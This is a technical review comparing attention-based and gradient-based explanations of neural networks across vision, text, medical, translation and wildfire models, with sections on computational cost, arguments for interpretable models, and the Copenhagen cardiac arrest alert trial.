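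They also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it, so a pixel that lowered the logit counted as if it had raised it. This puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because its signs carry information. It does not affect rollout, because rollout's values are never negative.

Some gradient methods became very unstable on particular transformers. VarGrad, which reports how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the input, had an instability of 0.6 on ResNet-50, compared with 16.4 on the transformer ViT-B/16 and 73.5 on another transformer, Swin-B. A handful of photographs accounted for most of the Swin-B figure. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, went from 0.19 on ResNet-50 to 17.2 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM++ divides by a quantity that can come close to 0, and when it does, a tiny change in the photograph can change the map enormously. When Nishankar and colleagues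 repeated the test on 100 photographs, the median instability was 2.0 but the worst was 523. A triage model with this fault could give sensible explanations for most patients and erratic ones for a few.

The ranking of the methods by how often their peaks fell in the box also varied between classifiers, with an average rank correlation of only 0.35. A good result on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a transformer.

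*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a method that combines the two kinds of information. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation by keeping the attention weights fixed and passing relevance back only through the values. On ViT-B/16, the method located the relevant region better than all the methods it was compared with, including ones designed for transformers, although localization tests only plausibility. Using ordinary gradients through the attention block instead lowered its localization score from 0.711 to 0.624.

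### Sentiment and news bias

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared rollout, integrated gradients and SHAP on a DistilBERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For one positive review, integrated gradients highlighted "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout often highlighted punctuation and the classification token. Kancharla rates integrated gradients as the most faithful of the three, but this is a judgement of plausibility, because it is based on whether the highlighted words looked likely to influence the prediction.

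For Chen and colleagues' news-bias classifiers, gradient-weighted attention agreed with the experts' marked words more closely than last-layer attention or rollout did in all eight set-ups, scoring 0.04 to 0.20 higher than the better of the two. Scores varied widely between sentences, partly because the experts had marked fewer than two words in the average biased sentence. The comparison included no gradient method without attention, so it shows that gradients can improve attention but not that combining the two beats using gradients alone.

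Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the models to focus attention on the words the experts had marked. This improved the match between last-layer attention and the marked words for both RoBERTa models but worsened it for both BERT models.

The researchers then examined the attention heads directly by masking the experts' words, restoring the original activity of up to 30 heads and measuring how much of the prediction returned. The RoBERTa models had some of the most plausible explanations, but restoring a few heads often recovered little of their predictions. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. This experiment tests heads rather than highlighted words, so it does not score the explanations themselves, but it does show that a plausible highlight reveals little about how a model reached its answer.

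### Diagnosis codes and AttInGrad

*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) compares attention with several gradient methods on the same medical coding model. The model reads hospital discharge summaries and suggests codes for diagnoses and procedures. A human coder then has to find the evidence for each suggestion, and highlights could speed up the search. The attention weights in this model's final layer differ from code to code, unlike those in most classifiers.

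Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and gradient times input often made different mistakes. They therefore multiplied the two in a method they call AttInGrad:

AttInGrad_jn = a_jn × ‖e_n ⊙ ∂f_j/∂e_n‖

Here a_jn is the attention weight of token n for code j, e_n is the token's embedding, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient term of 0.1, while "pneumonia" has 0.2 and 0.6. Attention ranks the comma first, but AttInGrad ranks "pneumonia" first, with a score of 0.12 to the comma's 0.05. Because a length is never negative, AttInGrad cannot show whether a word counted for or against a code.

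They trained the model ten times from different starting values and compared the highlights with evidence annotators had marked in 61 summaries. The F1 scores below are percentages, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten runs.

| Explanation | Match with marked evidence (F1) | Explanations with no highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1% |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5% |
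| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2% |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0% |

Attention alone matched the evidence better than either gradient method, but left about a fifth of the explanations empty. AttInGrad did best on both measures. Even its score for matching the evidence is somewhat too low, because annotators sometimes marked only the first mention of a condition, so highlights on later mentions counted as errors.

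Edin and colleagues also measured faithfulness. AttInGrad beat attention on both comprehensiveness (whether the model's prediction depends on the highlighted words) and sufficiency (whether those words alone are enough for the prediction). It beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but did slightly worse on sufficiency. The combination was therefore more faithful than attention, but not clearly more faithful than gradients.

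Much of AttInGrad's advantage over attention arose because attention often gave large weights to punctuation. Tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these tokens to 0, the F1 of attention rose from 36.5 to 40.2 and that of AttInGrad from 41.5 to 42.4, which reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 2.2. A developer could therefore get more than half of the improvement by setting these scores to 0, without computing gradients.

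Their explanation is that the network stores information about nearby words at the positions of punctuation marks. Training does not determine which positions the network uses, so the attention weights can differ from run to run. If they are right, a large weight on a comma may correctly show where the final layer got its information, even though the comma itself meant nothing. Setting that weight to 0 makes the attention explanation more plausible but hides something the model did.

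Results from training the model on the marked evidence support this account. The training raised the F1 score of attention to 42.2 but left that of gradient times input almost unchanged at 32.0. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected the attention weights and did little to change what the model relied on.

### Teaching a second translation model

Attention explanations had their largest advantage over gradient explanations in a test that used explanations to help train a model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) took attributions from a trained translation model, the teacher, and gave them to an untrained one, the student. Each attribution map has a number for every pair of source and translated words. They combined these numbers with the student's own attention scores by adding,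 multiplying, averaging or replacing, and then trained the student on 220,000 sentence pairs. If a map captures how the source relates to the translation, it should help the student translate.

The translations were scored by BLEU, which measures their overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Without any attributions, the German-to-English student scored about 26. The table shows how much the score rose when the attribution maps were multiplied into the attention scores of the student's encoder, which reads the German sentence. Value zeroing sets one word's value in the attention layers to zero and measures how much the other positions change.

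| Teacher | Attention | Integrated gradients | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | +20.0 | +9.6 | +19.9 |
| mBART | +12.9 | +2.7 | +25.3 |

The advantage of attention depended on the set-up. With the larger teacher, mBART, attention maps put much of their weight on the last word of the source. The student did worse with these maps than without them when they were added, averaged in or used as a replacement. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues inserted Marian's maps where the student connects the translation to the source, attention did not help in any of the four versions and lowered the score by up to 10.1. Multiplying by integrated gradients in the same place raised the score by 2.6.

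These scores are also poor evidence of faithfulness. The maps came from the correct translation, and the student received them during both training and testing, so a map could score well simply by giving better hints about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is idealised and use the scores only to rank the methods.

The test also favours attention because the student uses each map inside its own attention layers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps and found that the maps it reproduced most accurately also helped the student most. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce, so they may have done best because a transformer can use them easily, even if they describe the teacher no better than gradients do. Ding and colleagues' word-alignment result, which favoured saliency methods, is consistent with this.

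### Heart recordings

The evidence from medical signals is less direct. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Most of the methods use gradients, and because the networks are convolutional, none uses attention. The study therefore tests how far gradients can be trusted on a medical signal, but it does not compare them with attention.

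The study used 873,710 recordings and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The study then replaced the 30% of each recording that an explanation method ranked highest with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring points. If the ranking is faithful, the AUROC should fall sharply.

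The score fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking and to about 0.65 with the plain gradient or gradient times input. It fell to 0.75 with most of the other methods, but only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM. By this test, SmoothGrad identified what the networks relied on, while Grad-CAM largely missed it.

In the weight randomisation check, the researchers took a network for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and replaced its trained weights with random ones layer by layer. Most explanations lost all resemblance to the originals. Those from SmoothGrad and the plain gradient kept some, even when nothing the network had learned remained, so part of their pattern must come from the recording or the network's architecture. Neither method fully passed the check, though one of them had done best when the researchers altered the recording.

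Arends and colleagues also compared explanations across networks trained from different starting values. The average correlation was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and between 0.41 and 0.65 for most other methods. Equally accurate networks can compute different functions and rely on different parts of a heartbeat, in which case faithful explanations should differ. Arends and colleagues treat the low correlations as a failure of implementation invariance, but the correlations are a better argument against using one network's explanation to discover new signs of disease.

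Arends and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful and unsuitable for critical uses. Their results support this most clearly for Grad-CAM. They also show why gradient times input is a risky choice for such signals. It multiplies the gradient by the height of the signal, so it favours tall peaks. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation partly by the absence of a small wave before each beat, and the flat line in its place would get almost no attribution.

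### Sepsis in intensive care

*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with SHAP on a model that predicts sepsis up to six hours ahead. It shows how attention relates to a method that explains the model's output, although it does not compare attention with gradients.

The data came from 40,336 intensive care patients, with hourly vital signs, laboratory results and background details such as age. The model combines convolutional layers with a transformer. It detected about 75% of the sepsis cases but raised many false alarms, so its F1 score was 0.454. For each variable, the researchers averaged the attention weights over heads, hours and patients. Heart rate received the most attention, 21.4% of the total.

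Attention and SHAP both emphasised heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They partly disagreed on four other variables. SHAP gave more importance to laboratory results such as glucose and white blood cell count, while attention sometimes gave more to respiratory rate and temperature.

Taparugssanagorn and colleagues attribute this to how often staff take each measurement. Vital signs are available nearly every hour and help the transformer follow a patient's course. Laboratory results are often missing but may change the risk score considerably when they arrive. A doctor who read the attention weights as the reasons for a score could therefore overlook an abnormal white cell count that had raised it.

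The agreement on four variables is weaker support for the explanations than it seems, because all four are well-known signs of serious illness, and two methods could both rank them highly without describing this particular model accurately. The explanations also remained stable when the researchers varied the data or left out a whole hospital unit. The SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.91, and the alignment of attention over time averaged 0.88. But stability alone does not show that an explanation is informative, since rollout's nearly flat maps of photographs were also stable.

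To settle the disagreement, the researchers could replace each patient's glucose and then temperature with typical values and see which replacement changes the risk score more. Their removal experiments do not show this, because they took out whole groups of inputs or parts of the network.

### A wildfire forecast with both explanations

*TeleViT1.0* (Prapas, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applied rollout and integrated gradients to TeleViT, a transformer that forecasts where in the world vegetation will burn during an eight-day period, up to about four months ahead. Fire agencies could use such forecasts to clear fuel and position crews in advance.

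TeleViT combines three kinds of input:

- a detailed map of the target region, with ten drivers of fire such as weather and vegetation
- a coarser map of the same drivers for the whole world
- ten monthly values for each of ten climate indices, which track large-scale patterns such as El Niño

It divides these into 25 local tokens, 72 global tokens and 100 index tokens. All 197 pass through eight attention layers with eight heads each. Each local token then produces the forecast for its own part of the region.

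Only the local tokens produce forecasts, so Prapas and colleagues used rollout to estimate how much information those tokens received from each of the three groups. From their analyses of attention and attributions, they conclude that the model relies mainly on the local tokens, while the global maps and climate indices add coarse context.

The number of tokens in each group affects how to interpret such shares. If every layer spread its attention evenly, rollout would assign about 13% to the local tokens and 51% to the climate indices, because there are four times as many index tokens. A local share of 40% would therefore be about three times the share expected under even attention, while a 40% share for the indices would be lower than expected.

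Rollout cannot show which local variable mattered because each local token mixes all the variables for 256 map cells. One attention weight therefore applies to dryness, temperature and population together. Prapas and colleagues instead used integrated gradients to find the most important variable in each part of the region. They added up the model's scores for burning and used a baseline of zeros, which stands for average conditions because they had rescaled the inputs.

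This baseline makes sense for soil moisture, where a fire manager might well ask how much unusual dryness raised the forecast. It is less informative for a single climate index, because an index close to its average gets almost no attribution even if a neutral year strongly affects the forecast. Three of the ten indices also track El Niño in different ways, so the method may split El Niño's influence among them. A small attribution for any one of them would not show that El Niño had little effect on the forecast.

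Attention has a different limitation here. Each index token holds one index for one month, so rollout can single out, for example, the El Niño index from six months earlier. But a large weight would show only that attention could carry information from that token to the forecast, not that El Niño caused the fires or even that a different index value would have changed the forecast.

TeleViT's accuracy gives separate evidence of how much the distant inputs help. Prapas and colleagues measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a model finds more burned cells with fewer false alarms. For the nearest period, a transformer with only local inputs scored 0.617 and the full TeleViT scored 0.630. At about four months, the local transformer scored 0.582 and the versions of TeleViT with global maps scored 0.601 to 0.603. These small gains fit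 the conclusion that local conditions matter most, and suggest that distant ones help somewhat more at long range. However, the local transformer is a separate model and may use the local data differently, so the gains do not measure how much TeleViT itself relies on each group of inputs.

The two explanations measured different things, so the results don't show which is better. The researchers could compare them directly, because integrated gradients also assigns values to the global maps and the indices. They could add up the absolute attributions within each group, compare the totals with the rollout shares, then replace one group at a time with values from another year. The better explanation would be the one that gave the largest share to the group whose replacement changed the forecast most.

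### Results by task

The table lists the comparisons that included attention, alone or combined with gradients.

| Task | Winner | Measure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ViT-B/16 (Nishankar and colleagues) | Attention rollout | Instability, lower is better | 0.090, against 0.699 for SmoothGrad |
| Photographs, ViT-B/16 (Nishankar and colleagues) | Integrated gradients over rollout, inconclusive | Faithfulness estimate | 0.016, against −0.120 |
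| Photographs, ViT-B/16 (Nishankar and colleagues) | Tie between rollout and integrated gradients | Peak in the box | 0.64 each |
| Film reviews (Kancharla) | Integrated gradients | Inspection by eye | No score |
| News bias (Chen and colleagues) | Gradient-weighted attention | Match with experts' words | 0.04 to 0.20 over attention alone |
| Diagnosis codes (Edin and colleagues) | AttInGrad | Match with marked evidence | 41.5, against 36.6 for attention and 31.9 for integrated gradients |
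| German–English translation, Marian (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | Attention, level with value zeroing | Gain in the student's BLEU | 20.0, against 9.6 for integrated gradients |
| Sepsis (Taparugssanagorn and colleagues) | None | Importance of variables | Attention and SHAP agree on four and partly disagree on four |
| Wildfire (Prapas and colleagues) | None | No common measure | – |

TeleViT is the only public safety model in the table, and its row has no score. The sepsis model also predicts an emergency, but for patients already under close observation, and its comparison does not include gradients. Rayhan and Hashem tested the attention weights of their Chicago crime model but did not compare them with gradients. A dispatch centre or fire agency therefore cannot use this table to choose between the methods and would have to compare them on its own model.

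## What each explanation costs in computation and predictive accuracy

The computation needed for a gradient or attention explanation depends on how often the model has to run and how much it has to keep in memory. Predictive accuracy may also fall if an agency has to choose a different kind of model to get an explanation that staff can read.

### Counting the work

One forward pass, which produces one risk score, is a convenient unit of computation. Most of its work is multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of an efficient way to retrain language models, counts the multiplications for an N-by-N matrix. The forward pass takes N². In training, the backward pass takes N² for the gradients with respect to the layer's inputs and another N² for those with respect to its weights. A backward pass therefore takes about two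 units, and one gradient takes about three, because a forward pass has to come first. The research group Epoch AI found that the ratio of backward to forward work can range from 1 to 3 but is close to 2 for most deep networks.

An attribution does not require gradients with respect to the weights. If the developer freezes the weights, the software skips those gradients, and one input gradient takes about two units of computation. The saving is smaller for long texts because attention layers multiply queries by keys, and the backward pass must compute the gradients of both.

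| Explanation | Cost in forward passes | With frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stored attention weights | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| One gradient, or gradient times input | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 150 | 100 |
| Deleting each of 100 words in turn | 100 | 100 |

These figures assume a model with one output, such as a risk score. A model that writes text has an output for every token, so explaining each token separately takes one backward pass per token. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) avoids this in its comparison of computation by combining 2,000 tokens into one quantity before differentiating. It also counts 50 forward passes for removing 50 image regions one at a time, and no extra passes for reading attention weights the model has kept.

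Relevance propagation can take as little computation as a single gradient. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to transformers in *AttnLRP*, with rules for passing relevance back through the attention softmax and through products such as query times key. AttnLRP changes how the backward pass divides the output but still needs only one pass.

### Memory for the backward pass

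When a model only has to produce a score, the software can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. The backward pass needs those results again, so the software has to store them. Raschka points out in a comparison of ways to retrain language models that freezing the weights does not remove the need to store them.

Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing the results of only some layers and recomputing the rest. In a network of 64 layers, the software might store the results of every eighth layer and recompute the layers between them in groups of eight. It then holds about 16 layers' results at a time instead of 64. In general, the memory needed grows with the square root of the number of layers. Checkpointing requires a second forward pass, which raises the computation for one gradient from three units to four.

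Even so, memory can limit which methods are possible. Achtibat and colleagues ran AttnLRP on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using four graphics processors with 40 GB each. On longer texts, it needed more than the 160 GB available. At 16 bits per weight, the model alone would take 140 GB. Methods that delete words need many more forward passes but don't need to keep intermediate results, so they can run on any machine that can run the model.

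Integrated gradients can run faster by using more memory. The points on its straight path do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. The operator waits less, although the number of multiplications stays the same. A batch of 50 points needs about 50 times as much memory for stored results as a single point. As a compromise, Huang and Chan used 16 steps in two batches of eight on a 48 GB card.

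Guided IG cannot use this shortcut, because each move depends on the gradient at the previous point. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), Guided IG took 31.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.6 for ordinary integrated gradients. At those rates, 50 steps would take 1.6 seconds instead of 0.08.

Batching also helps when there are several outputs to explain. A triage model with five urgency levels would normally need five backward passes to explain all of them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) packs several targets into one batch, which reduces running time but uses more memory. The streaming version of *READ* (2026), which explains video models built without attention, lowers peak memory but takes somewhat longer to run, and its attribution maps are just as good.

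### When attention weights are not free

Reading attention costs almost nothing only if the model has kept its attention matrices. With 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, the storage is

layers × heads × length² × 4 bytes

For a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads, this gives:

| Length in tokens | All heads | Averaged over heads |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 151 MB | 12.6 MB |
| 2,048 | 2.4 GB | 201 MB |
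| 8,192 | 38.7 GB | 3.2 GB |

A 400-second call at 150 words a minute has 1,000 words, or perhaps 1,300 tokens, and its attention matrices would need about 1 GB of memory. A long hospital record could reach 8,192 tokens, and its matrices would not fit on many graphics processors.

Most current software avoids storing attention weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the documentation of a widely used library of transformer models, explains that basic attention builds the full matrix of these weights in memory, which slows the model down. Faster versions such as FlashAttention do the same calculation in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, adding each block's contribution to the output and then discarding its weights. The risk score is the same apart from rounding, but no attention weights are left to read.

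A developer can still request the weights, but the model must then use a slower version of attention. According to Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, the fast attention built into PyTorch, the software most researchers use for neural networks, cannot return them, so Hugging Face's library switches to the basic version. A dispatch service could keep the fast version for scoring and use the basic one to rerun only the calls it wants to explain. Each attention explanation would then take about one forward pass, still far less computation than integrated gradients.

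Some heat maps need much less than the full matrices. To show the last layer's weights from the classification token, the software needs to compute only one row per head, which is 6,144 numbers for 512 tokens. Rollout needs matrices from every layer, although the software can average them over heads first. Multiplying only the classification token's row through the stored averages takes little computation. At 8,192 tokens, a developer without 3.2 GB to spare for the averages could instead multiply the full matrices together during the forward pass, but this would take about three times as much computation as the forward pass itself if each position holds 768 numbers.

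Plain gradients and integrated gradients work with the fast attention implementations, which recompute the attention weights block by block during the backward pass. Gradient-weighted attention needs both the weights and their gradients. If the software stores both in full, the table's figures for all heads double.

### Measured running times

Huang and Chan timed explanations of film-review classifications by Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Nishankar and colleagues timed theirs on image classifiers.

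| Method | Llama 3.1, film reviews | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 s (last layer) | 0.041 s (rollout) |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 s | 0.032 s |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.057 s |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 s (16 steps) | 0.48 s |
| Occlusion | – | 11.0 s |

On Llama, a gradient took about twice as long as attention. If most of the 0.31 seconds went into the forward pass, that ratio matches the estimate for frozen weights. Integrated gradients took ten times as long as one gradient rather than 16 times, probably because of batching.

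Rollout took longer than a gradient in the image results, but this does not show that attention takes more computation, because Nishankar and colleagues averaged the gradient times over eight models, some of them much smaller than the one model on which they ran rollout. Their times are also rough, since they report a shorter time for SmoothGrad, which averages several gradients, than for a single plain gradient. Only the large differences are reliable, such as the factor of 15 between integrated gradients and the plain gradient. Kancharla also found rollout much faster than integrated gradients on the smaller text model DistilBERT.

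Faster methods can be more faithful than slower ones. Achtibat and colleagues deleted words from film reviews in order of relevance and then in reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A larger gap indicates a more faithful explanation. AttnLRP scored 2.50, gradient-weighted rollout 1.61, integrated gradients 1.23, gradient times input 0.12 and plain rollout −0.64. The two best methods each need one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs many.

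Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP, but an independent comparison by Nishankar and colleagues did not reproduce its lead over other methods. On their vision transformer, AttnLRP had a faithfulness estimate of −0.025 and integrated gradients had 0.016, although their test could not reliably distinguish the methods.

AttnLRP also takes more work to install and maintain. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), it depends on a specialised toolbox that replaces PyTorch's backward function in every layer. Nishankar and colleagues could use it on only one of their seven vision transformers because the toolbox has no rules for the attention types in the other six. An agency that updates its model may have to wait for new rules or write them, whereas ordinary gradients don't need such rules.

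### A budget for emergency calls

The Copenhagen cardiac arrest model can illustrate how much computation explanations might require in a dispatch service. In the trial described by Blomberg and colleagues, the model scored 169,049 calls over 487 days, once for every second of each call, and flagged 5,847 of them. It gave no explanations, so the computing budget below is hypothetical.

The budget assumes that calls last 400 seconds on average. Calls about the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial's main analysis averaged 6.7 to 6.9 minutes, but other calls may be shorter. The budget also assumes that every forward pass takes the same amount of computation, and it counts each gradient as three units.

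| What the service computes | Forward passes | Compared with scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 67.6 million | 1 |
| Scores, plus integrated gradients once per alert | 68.5 million | 1.013 |
| Scores, plus one gradient every second | 270 million | 4 |
| Scores, plus integrated gradients every second | 10.2 billion | 151 |

Using 50-step integrated gradients to explain only the alerts adds 5,847 × 150 = 877,050 units of computation, or about 1.3%. If calls last only 200 seconds, the increase doubles to 2.6%. Refreshing the explanation every second for a minute after each alert would add about 78%.

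Explaining every second of every call would multiply the computation by about 150, which might still be practical for a small model. Scoring would require an average of 1.6 forward passes a second. If each took 10 milliseconds, scoring would keep one processor busy less than 2% of the time, and explaining every second would occupy about two and a half processors, and more at busy hours. But there is little reason to explain scores that don't trigger an alert.

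The delay for each alert matters more than the total. At the speed Huang and Chan measured, 50 steps on Llama 3.1 would take about 20 seconds. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial recognised the arrest an average of about 20 seconds after the alert, so many explanations would arrive too late. A single gradient would take less than a second. A smaller model, larger batches or more processors would also shorten the wait.

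Wildfire and crime forecasts leave much more time for explanations. The Chicago crime model makes 308 forecasts every four hours. Explaining all 308 with 50-step integrated gradients would take about as much computation as 46,000 forward passes, which is modest for a small network.

### Does readable attention cost accuracy?

Gradient attribution leaves accuracy unchanged because developers can apply it to any differentiable model after training. Attention weights exist only if the developers built attention layers into the model. Adding them to a finished network means training and validating a new one. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an agency that receives only scores from a vendor cannot compute either.

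Attention layers often improve accuracy or leave it unchanged. They improved predictions in Gligorijevic and colleagues' emergency department model and in the Chicago crime model, but a transformer did not improve them for stroke calls in Copenhagen.

Predictive accuracy is more likely to fall when developers restrict a network to make its attention weights easier to interpret. One such restriction is to process each word separately before the attention layer, so that each weight applies only to the word it highlights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. When their word-by-word network used attention weights learned by a recurrent network, its F1 score came within about 0.02 of the recurrent network's on all four tasks.

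That loss is small, but the restricted network still relied on the recurrent one to set each word's weight. A reader could see the weights but not follow how the model chose them. With equal weights, the restricted network did far worse on diabetes. Much of its accuracy there therefore came from the recurrent network, which remained hard to interpret.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that agencies should avoid the problem by using models people can understand directly. She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. Even a correct heat map shows only which parts of an image a network used. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute"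 look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog, so the map for the right answer does little to explain why it is right.

Her second argument is that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, especially when the data consist of meaningful fields such as age or number of arrests. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Her main example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. She concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

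The first argument applies most directly to methods that approximate a network with a simpler model. A gradient is an exact calculation on the network itself, and errors arise when people take it to measure something it does not. Rudin's point about heat maps still applies to both gradients and attention. Displaying attention weights does not make a transformer interpretable by her standard, because the values and later layers remain unreadable.

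A points table needs meaningful fields, and emergency calls and triage notes do not arrive in that form. Something has to detect in the audio that the caller said "not breathing" before the table can use it, and the best detector may be a deep network. A service could still use the network only to fill in the fields and have a simple table turn them into a score. A dispatcher who heard the call could then correct a wrong field, which she cannot do with a wrong attribution. But the score would leave out any evidence that the fields do not cover, such as the caller's tone.

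The philosopher Alex John London objects to making interpretability a condition for use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors have long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. He thinks careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation, and that insisting on interpretability could harm patients if it rules out a more accurate system. But tests may not reveal that a model depends on something like a hospital tag if the test images carry the same tag.

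Rudin and London disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because her rule applies when an interpretable model is equally accurate, and he worries that it may not be. An agency can find out whether it is for its own task by building both an interpretable model and a deep one and testing them on the same cases. Wildfire and crime records already consist of meaningful fields, so a simple model is a natural first choice for those tasks.

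Choosing between a deep model and a points table is hard when the difference in accuracy is small. Suppose the deep model recognises 850 of 1,000 cardiac arrests and the table recognises 830, with the same number of false alarms. The table would detect 20 fewer arrests, but dispatchers could make up the difference if understanding its alerts led them to act on enough more of them.

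## What explanations do for the people who act on the score

A dispatcher who sees a cardiac arrest alert has to decide whether to act on it while the caller is still talking. An explanation helps her if it leads her to act on more of the true alerts and fewer of the false ones in the time she has. The most useful explanation points to something she can check, such as a phrase she can ask the caller about.

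This is different from making her trust the system. Suppose a service receives 100 alerts, of which 18 are true, about the same share as in Copenhagen. The other figures in the table are invented. Persuasive reasons look convincing with every alert, while informative reasons look weaker when the alert is false.

| What the dispatcher sees | True alerts she acts on | False alerts she acts on | Difference in shares |
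|---|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 15 of 18 | 41 of 82 | 0.33 |
| Alert with persuasive reasons | 17 of 18 | 70 of 82 | 0.09 |
| Alert with informative reasons | 17 of 18 | 25 of 82 | 0.64 |

The last column is the share of true alerts a dispatcher acts on minus the share of false ones. She scores 0 if she acts on every alert or on none. Both kinds of reasons lead her to catch two more arrests and might raise her trust, but the persuasive reasons cause 29 more needless responses, while the informative ones prevent 16. Counting only recognised arrests, or only asking dispatchers how they felt about the system, could not reveal this difference. A real service would also have to weigh the two kinds of error differently, because missing an arrest is usually worse than sending an ambulance for nothing.

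A faithful explanation does not always help. In the tax example, one led the auditor to an honest entry. But faithfulness affects what an operator can learn by checking the highlighted input. Suppose the explanation highlights "not breathing", and the caller, when asked again, says the patient is breathing normally. If the model relied on that phrase, the reason for the alert is gone. If it relied on something else, the alert may still be right, and the dispatcher would be wrong to dismiss it.

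### The Copenhagen trial

The only randomised evidence on emergency calls comes from the Copenhagen service, where Blomberg and colleagues tested alerts that included no explanation. The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The servers were too small for the workload, so the model processed only about three quarters of the calls.

Of the calls it flagged, 5,242 were eligible for the trial. A computer randomly assigned 2,581 of them to a group in which the dispatcher saw the alert and 2,661 to a group in which the system only recorded it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle staffed by a physician immediately.

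Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 of the randomised calls, mostly because the patient was not in cardiac arrest. They also excluded calls in which somebody had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), repeat calls and calls from the police. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% | .15 |
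| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | .47 |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for recognition, calculated from the counts, runs from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better. The trial therefore did not show that alerts help, but a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

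The trial also left little room for alerts to improve recognition. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The analysis included only arrests that the model had flagged. Across all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Hildt notes that the model and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, although the model missed fewer.

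The model's weakness was false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value), while dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected an arrest. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%.

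That is a smaller burden than one would expect from a positive predictive value of 17.8%. Dispatchers sent the full response anyway in nearly two thirds of the 4,283 false alerts, presumably because the patients were seriously ill in some other way. Whether 28 responses are worth one more recognised arrest depends on how busy the ambulances are.

The main analysis left out false alerts, so it could not show whether alerts made dispatchers send more needless responses. A future trial of explanations should include false alerts in its analysis. With about 2,100 of them in each group, the trial could measure a difference in needless responses to within about 3 percentage points, which is more precise than the Copenhagen estimate for recognition.

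The design may also have hidden some benefit. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so what they learned from visible alerts could have improved their work when the alerts were hidden. Blomberg and colleagues also think they should have given the dispatchers more training.

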